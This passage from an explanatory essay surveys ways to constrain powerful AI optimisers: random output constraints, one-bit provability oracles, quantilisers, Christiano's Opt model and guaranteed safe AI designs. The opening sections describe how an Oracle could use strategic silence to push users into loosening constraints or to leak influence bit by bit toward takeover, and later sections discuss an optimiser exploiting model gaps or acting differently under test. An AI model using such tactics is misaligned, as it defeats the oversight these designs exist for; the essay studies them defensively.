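The added constraint makes the search harder. An optimiser that could only generate acceptable outputs at random would need an average of 32,768 to find one that passes all 15 checks. If the optimiser returns nothing, the user can't tell whether no acceptable output passes the checks, the optimiser failed to find one that does, or it found one and withheld it.

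After a silence, a natural response is to lower *m* and ask again, which Fischer warns could be very dangerous. An Oracle could stay silent until *m* is low enough for a dangerous output to survive. In the example, the expected number of dangerous survivors reaches one when *m* falls to 2⁵. Keeping *m* fixed and drawing a new *R* after each silence is safer, but the risk still adds up. It can reach about 1% after ten draws, and if the Oracle can wait for around a thousand, a dangerous output will probably survive in at least one of them.

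A commenter called Lucius notes that the decision to answer or stay silent gives the Oracle one bit of influence per question. He asks whether an AI could conquer the world with a kilobyte delivered this way, and answers "Maybe". Fischer thinks the Oracle could gain more than a kilobyte of influence if people let it lead them into asking more questions or loosening the constraint. He proposes comparing several Oracles and retraining or discarding any that seem to withhold answers, but admits that this would fail if all sufficiently capable Oracles adopted the same strategy. He calls the method a last resort and would prefer that nobody build such an Oracle.

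### Answers that leave no choice

If the specification has exactly one solution, the optimiser can only return that solution or nothing. The specification "two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 105" permits 3 × 35, 5 × 21, 7 × 15 and the reverse of each pair. Adding "with the smallest possible first factor" leaves only 3 × 35.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an earlier LessWrong post, starts from a stricter design. An AI tries to prove a theorem chosen in advance. The system's only output is one bit from a proof checker, which reports whether the AI succeeded and discards the proof. The AI cannot get a false theorem reported as proved. The post notes that a report of failure, like "no factors found" earlier, proves nothing.

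One bit is often too little information to be useful. A commenter objects that learning that a design for a nanotechnology device exists doesn't tell anyone how to build it. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky arrives at the one-bit design through an imagined conversation between Alice, who proposes ever tighter restrictions, and Bob, who finds ways around them. Bob eventually agrees that the system might work, but complains that the restrictions have made it useless for preventing a catastrophe, because AI safety researchers rarely know which theorem they need.

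Many single bits can add up to a full answer. The method in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* is to ask for the shortest acceptable output and, if several have the same length, the one that comes first in alphabetical order. Suppose the shortest acceptable outputs are 0110, 1001 and 1011. The user asks:

1. Does any acceptable output of length 4 start with 0? Yes.
2. Does any start with 00? No, so the second bit is 1.
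3. Does any start with 010? No, so the third bit is 1.
4. Is 0110 acceptable? Yes.

Each question has only one correct answer, fixed in advance. An acceptable output proves a "yes", but a "no" means that no acceptable output of a certain kind exists, which may have no short certificate. The post therefore relies on the interactive proofs described earlier, although it is unclear how much extra work they take even for a very capable AI. Random constraints take much less computation to check, because the verifier only has to run its original test and compute a hash.

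The AI still controls when and whether it answers. The user can remove its control over timing by releasing every result at a fixed time. A strict rule can limit its control over whether to answer, but not remove it. If an answer takes 1,000 questions and the user gives up permanently at the first silence, the exchange can end in only 1,001 ways, so the AI can convey at most about ten bits through silence. It can convey more if the user responds to silence by asking something else. The post calls strategic silence a "potentially fatal obstacle".

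A unique answer can also be harmful by bad luck. If the user asks for the shortest program that performs well on some test, the AI cannot influence which program that is, but the program may still be unsafe in other situations.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit selection, called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top share *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of the distribution.

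A quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution. For any non-negative cost, the expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, even if nobody has written the cost down. Suppose the base distribution contains 1,000 equally likely plans, and the highest-scoring one is catastrophic. A maximiser always picks it. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 picks it 1% of the time, and one with *q* = 0.01 picks it 10% of the time. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's results, no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better.

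The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions often have very good or very bad results, and when they make repeated decisions. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions, each between two equally likely actions, and one sequence of choices is catastrophic. The base distribution produces that sequence about once in a million times. A quantiliser with *q* = ½ always takes the higher-ranked action, so it will produce the sequence with certainty if the utility function happens to rank each action in it above the alternative. The same quantiliser would at most double the original probability if it were applied once to whole sequences. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version that chooses an entire policy for a sequence of decisions.

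#### Theory and experiment

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee helps. He splits the true score into a stated part that the agent can calculate and a hidden part that it can't. He uses people's demonstrations as the base distribution and assumes that the hidden part is not too bad on average in them. If the hidden part can lower the true score by any amount but raise it only by a limited amount, a quantiliser gives the best guarantee. If it can also raise the score by any amount, quantilisers have no guarantee, and only plain imitation of the demonstrations has one.

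Carey then tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor stated scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its stated score measured how far it leaned, so an agent that maximised the score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers achieved better true scores than the maximisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's neural networks only approximated a quantiliser, which may explain the mismatch with the theory. The experiments support limiting optimisation when the score is wrong, but they don't show that quantilising generally improves on copying people.

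#### Who draws the sample?

A quantiliser is safe only if a trusted party makes the random draw. A verifier that receives one action cannot check whether the optimiser drew it at random or picked it on purpose. For *q* = 0.1, trusted code can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score them and pick one of the best 100 at random. For *q* = 10⁻¹², finding one good enough action this way would take about a trillion draws, so the user needs an optimiser to search for it.

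Fischer's random constraints fill this gap, because the user supplies the randomness and the verifier can check it. When *m* is about |*S*|, roughly one acceptable output survives, so, as Fischer notes, the Oracle in effect draws a random sample from *S*. This approximates a quantiliser whose base distribution treats all possible outputs as equally likely. That is a much worse base distribution than human behaviour, but Fischer also describes how to weight the outputs to imitate a different distribution.

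### Christiano's toy model

Fischer's Oracle may have an aim of its own. Christiano (2019), in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, considers an optimiser that has none. It is an imaginary box called Opt. The user gives it a program *U* that assigns a score to every string of *n* bits, and it returns

$$\mathrm{Opt}(U) = \arg\max_x U(x)$$

at only *n* times the cost of running *U* once. For 100-bit strings this is the cost of 100 evaluations, while trying every string would take about 10³⁰. Opt has no freedom except among tied outputs, so any danger has to come from the program that the user asks it to maximise.

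Christiano first describes how to build a capable but unsafe AI with two calls to Opt. The builders collect data from many sensors, including a "reward channel". They use Opt to find a program *M* that predicts the data well, and then to find a policy π that earns a high reward interacting with *M*. Such a policy might gain influence over the world to secure its reward. Christiano wants an AI that is just as good at gaining influence but uses it for people's benefit and stays responsive to their instructions. It should also require only slightly more resources, or at worst a constant factor more, because otherwise people might choose the unsafe version.

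Christiano hopes to use Opt to find a second policy, π⁺, that answers questions using "everything π knows". People could then ask it what to do. This requires a score that rewards good answers, and an argument that a suitable π⁺ exists and is only slightly more complicated than π. Christiano has neither, and he acknowledges that "everything π knows" is a slippery phrase.

#### Where it stalls

For ordinary machine learning, Christiano would train π⁺ by *iterated amplification*, in which copies of the current AI help to evaluate the next version. In the comments on the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asks whether this fails with Opt because amplification needs many calls to Opt, while the unsafe AI needs only two. Christiano agrees, but adds that the overhead might be acceptable if each policy were twice as long as the one that oversees it, because *n* + *n*/2 + *n*/4 + … is less than 2*n*.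 He still expects a solution to avoid amplification.

Ordinary training improves a model in many small steps, so the current model can help score the next step without a separate search. Dai asks how anyone would know that a step that makes the model better at its task doesn't also make it worse at evaluation. Christiano suggests training on a mixture, perhaps half the task and half the evaluation work. He concedes that this leaves several difficulties, including that the evaluation work changes as the model does.

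Dai also explains the obstacle in terms of computational complexity. Opt can search for a flaw in a given AI design if a program can recognise a flaw. Designing a safe AI means finding a design for which no flaw exists, which puts one search inside another. Another commenter, Buck, similarly argues that a single call to Opt cannot find the policy with the best worst case, because the program given to Opt would itself have to call Opt.

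Buck notes that Opt still allows a useful check. The user first obtains a policy by any method, then uses Opt to search for an input on which the policy behaves badly, and runs the policy only if no such input exists, so in the worst case the system does nothing. This propose-and-check pipeline works because Opt always finds the maximum. If *U* scores bad behaviour as 1 and everything else as 0, and Opt returns an input that scores 0, then no bad input exists. The same result from Fischer's Oracle would prove nothing, since the Oracle might return an input that scores 0 even when a bad one exists.

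The check also needs a program that recognises bad behaviour. A commenter, Ofer, doubts that people could write one, especially for a policy that behaves differently when someone tests it. Christiano hopes to get most of that program from Opt too. He argues that anyone who can't judge behaviour on a single input also can't tell Opt what to look for.

Dai suggests first designing any safe AI that uses Opt, however slow. Christiano would allow a polynomial slowdown but wants to keep some limit, because a limit narrows the search and makes it easier to prove the task impossible. He would value a clear proof of impossibility. Dai replies that such a proof may not exist even if the task is impossible. Cryptographers trust a cipher mostly because many skilled people have failed to break it, and they know of no general way to prove that no faster cipher could be secure.

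## From a proof about a model to safety in the world

A proof that a self-driving car never hits a wall applies to a mathematical model in which the car has a stated speed and braking force. To conclude that a real car is safe, a user needs two further claims that the verifier does not check.

Let *M*(*y*) be the set of histories that the model allows when candidate *y* is in use, and *R*(*y*) the set that can really occur. Let *S* be the set of histories that meet the specification, and *G* the set that people would find acceptable. The full argument is

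$$R(y) \subseteq M(y) \subseteq S \subseteq G.$$

The verifier proves only that everything the model allows meets the specification. For that proof to establish that the real system is safe, the model must also cover everything the system can do, and the specification must rule out everything that people would object to.

The car from the earlier example can fail at the left-hand step. Its filter assumed braking at 5 m/s², which stops the car from 20 m/s in 40 metres. On a wet road it may brake at only 4 m/s² and need 50 metres. It would then hit a wall 40 metres away at about 9 m/s, even though the proof contains no mistake. Real systems have failed in a similar way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

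The right-hand step could fail for a household robot that looks after an elderly man, if its specification is that he must not fall. The robot could meet this specification, both in the model and in his home, by keeping him in his chair all day. In ordinary homes, having few falls is a sign of good care because carers do not confine people to their chairs. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy can stop tracking what people care about once a system optimises for it.

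### Allowing for error in the model

A model can allow for its own error by using a set of probability distributions instead of one. This helps with *Knightian* uncertainty, where nobody knows enough to assign a probability. Call the set 𝒫. The verifier then has to prove

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; P(\text{harm} \mid y) \;\le\; \delta.$$

If the true distribution belongs to 𝒫, the real probability of harm is at most *δ*, even if nobody knows which member of 𝒫 it is.

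Suppose a hospital has room for up to five backup generators and requires the probability that all of them fail in a power cut to be at most 0.1%. If each generator fails independently with probability *p*, then all *k* fail with probability *pᵏ*. The table shows how the answer depends on the set.

| What the model allows | Numbers of generators that pass |
|---|---|
| *p* is exactly 5%, failures independent | 3, 4 or 5 |
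| *p* is at most 12%, failures independent | 4 or 5 |
| *p* is at most 20%, failures independent | 5 |
| *p* is at most 30%, failures independent | none |
| *p* is exactly 5%, failures linked in any way | none |

A wider set is more likely to include the true distribution, but fewer candidates pass. In the last row's worst distribution, all the generators fail together 5% of the time, perhaps because they share contaminated fuel, so buying more doesn't help. The hospital could justify a narrower set by giving each generator its own fuel supply.

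The same method can account for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the model list a range of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier prove that the specification holds for all of them.

They also give a simple way to account for remaining doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For *ε* = 0.1%, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000, which is one reason to certify a system for a short period and then check it again. However, the bound *ε* must hold in the situations that the candidate brings about. A model that was wrong in 0.1% of past situations could be wrong far more often if the optimiser steers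 towards its errors.

### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture is a plan to build the whole chain for an AI system powerful enough to end the period of acute risk from AI. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, describe four steps. (Davidad is Dalrymple's nickname.)

1. AI models help people write a formal model of the world and a list of conditions that the system must meet.
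2. A learning algorithm searches for a strategy inside that model, and an automated check proves how well the strategy meets the conditions.
3. People examine the strategy with other methods, such as trying to make it fail.
4. The strategy goes into use under time limits. The main system might run for a week at a time, and the narrow agents it trains for a minute.

The left-hand step of the chain depends on the *scientific sufficiency hypothesis*, which says that people can build a world model accurate enough for a proof about it to carry over to reality, and that training an AI system on this model would take a feasible amount of compute. Dalrymple thinks the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The model could start at quantum chemistry instead of covering all of physics, because a system that passed the check would avoid risky experiments. It would use fine detail only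 where necessary, for example when a robot handles chemicals. Kolly and Segerie reply that nobody knows how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include.

The right-hand step depends on the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*, that people can find conditions which rule out catastrophe without having to describe everything they value. Dalrymple's example is that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect listeners' hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Most of the conditions would be prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's probability of dying. He expects these conditions to keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. Kolly and Segerie think it could be risky to rely on such a partial list for decades.

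The plan handles uncertainty with infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory that uses sets of distributions. Kolly and Segerie knew of no simulation built this way. They also report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, claims only three people fully understand the main series of articles about it. This is a serious obstacle because the plan requires many experts to audit the model line by line.

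### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a wider family of designs, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*. Each design has three parts besides the AI system itself:

- The *world model* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- The *safety specification* gives each pair of AI policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability of avoiding harm.
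- The *verifier* computes or bounds that score.

Without a world model, a specification can cover only the system's inputs and outputs. That is enough to certify that small changes to a photograph won't change an image classifier's label, but not to rule out physical harm, which depends on what happens after the output.

They rank the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked, regardless of how hard it is to build.

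| Part | Lower levels | Middle levels | Top levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a black-box simulator | Learned causal models that pass comparison with scientists' own, or that experts have fully audited | Models proved consistent with physical law, or a proof that covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None, human intuition, or plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties, logic with learned parts, or AI-written parts that people have audited | Comprehensive hand-written rules, or everything people want in every context |
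| Verifier (0–10) | None, tests, or automated attacks | Estimates that become exact only with unlimited time | Estimates with a known error after a finite time, a sound bound, or a proof that people can read |

A high level in one part can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a readable proof about a black-box simulator shows only how the system behaves in that simulator. Dalrymple and colleagues consider verifiers at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees, but their definition of "guaranteed safe" also allows estimates that are correct only in the limit. A system could therefore meet the definition without a sound verifier.

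They also offer a first definition of harm. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an operation leaves a patient at 0.5, and medication would have led to 0.8. The operation harmed the patient if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.4. The definition is precise, but someone has to choose the default, and no proof can show that the choice is right.

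### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to build and test a design of this kind. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple aimed to refute three claims by demonstration: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI systems trained to satisfy such specifications could not compete economically, and that nobody would use them even if they were competitive.

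He also hoped to change what governments and companies saw as rational. If verified systems could reduce the risk from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years, and meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, developers might agree to use powerful AI only inside such systems.

In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine-learning track, which was supposed to refute the second claim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the track was meant to develop would soon arrive without it, and that ARIA would probably have selected none of the applicants for its main phase. ARIA cancelled the track before choosing a team to build a verified system, so the decision is not evidence that such systems can't compete.

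ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's page on Dalrymple's programme, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as programme director, set out the new aims in a second thesis in May 2026. Ammann considers timely international agreement on the original workflow less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient to AI. It will put £18 million from the cancelled track towards an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Other teams will apply AI-assisted verification to real systems, starting with security-critical software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems,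 including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems use.

The new aim is more modest and has better evidence. It also avoids a weakness that Kolly and Segerie saw in the Open Agency Architecture, which was that the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year.

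### Does the search attack the theorem?

An optimiser that can find a policy for the whole world can probably also find gaps in what the theorem covers. The verifier accepts any policy that provably meets the specification in the model, including one that causes harm through a mechanism the model omits.

Dalrymple's answer is to require a policy to be safe in every model in the set of distributions, so the verifier rejects a hostile policy if its trick causes harm in even one of them. The designers don't have to know which model is true or which trick the optimiser will try, but some model in the set has to include the harm. The set must also be narrow enough for a useful policy to pass, unlike the set in the last row of the generator table. A commenter on the plan argued that if this works, a toy example should be able to show it, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and intended to produce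 one.

Dalrymple also expects that an AI could rarely deduce from existing data that the real dynamics differ from the best scientific theory. He may be right about physics, but software bugs and human weaknesses are more promising targets for a hostile optimiser because it can discover them without new science.

### Are adequate models out of reach?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. The software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 had a formal guarantee against certain internal faults, but the guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so about 80% would remain even if the software were perfect.

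Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, a verifier would have to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need the body's starting state, which is hard to measure. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

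A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating a body. This is a good reply for that machine, because its specification covers only the DNA sequence. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that verifies that a sequence's risk of any harmful use is below a stated limit. That would need a model of how molecules cause disease, and Dickson's objection fully applies to it.

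Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 framework, replies in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He adds that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter answers that scientists can't derive most everyday behaviour from those laws without further observations. For example, someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms ice takes under pressure. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves acknowledge that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, since a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure.

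Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. The first is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI system could succeed by watching what happens and correcting its course, as drivers do, and any model it did have might be impossible for people to audit. The second is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but making them explicit doesn't make them accurate enough to support a guarantee.

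#### Protecting a system and proving a program harmless

Another commenter argues that proving a program will not damage anything else is much harder than proving it keeps working correctly whatever an attacker sends it. Engineers can plausibly prove the latter because they have the program's code. The commenter's example of damage is a program sending a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a description of every system the program might reach, including that system's bugs.

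In reply to a similar question, Omohundro says that he focuses on the first task, making infrastructure safe against attack by AI. ARIA's programme shares this focus since its move to cybersecurity. The commenter who asked the question welcomes Omohundro's focus but notes that an AI could set up its own infrastructure in a hidden place, so protecting existing systems would be only a partial solution. Omohundro agrees that the years before all AI systems run on verified infrastructure would be the riskiest.

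### Can people judge a formal specification?

A specification for an AI system with broad powers could be very long, and critics of the Open Agency Architecture point out that people judge formal statements poorly even when they are only a few hundred lines long. People would have to use their informal judgments to approve the specification anyway, so the critics ask why it should not refer to those judgments directly.

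Dalrymple answers that informal judgments are inconsistent, both between people and within one person. He compares formal specifications to laws, which reduced harm by clearly defining some of the worst acts without also defining a good life.

The task also becomes more important as verification improves. Ammann expects that once AI systems do most of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine especially carefully. AI could also help with this examination. In the Open Agency Architecture, language models look for situations that meet the conditions but leave people unhappy, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest searching for cases where two proposed specifications give different results. For the household robot, such a search might find the man confined to his chair. When people recognise a case as bad, they can correct the specification.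 Even if the search finds nothing, the specification may still have gaps.

### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model and a specification haven't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather developers asked directly what could go wrong and why. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, and likes formal methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for them.

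Moving the problem is worthwhile if that makes it easier to solve. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so people may find it easier to check a world model than the AI system that acts in it. Chess is a favourable example, because its rules are a complete model of the game. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that only experience can show, for each area of use, whether the model or the policy is easier to understand.

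Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, has far too many weights to verify. A pipeline can avoid this problem by checking the model's output instead, such as a program or a plan. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes another approach, which he has tried on a toy example. An automated tool analysed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote ordinary code for the same task. His team then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. The proof covers the new code, so it is useful only if that code replaces the network.

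For many tasks, there may be no such code that performs as well as a trained network. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software wherever that software is competitive, but expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks. Developers would still need another way to deal with the risks of the machine learning systems used for those tasks.
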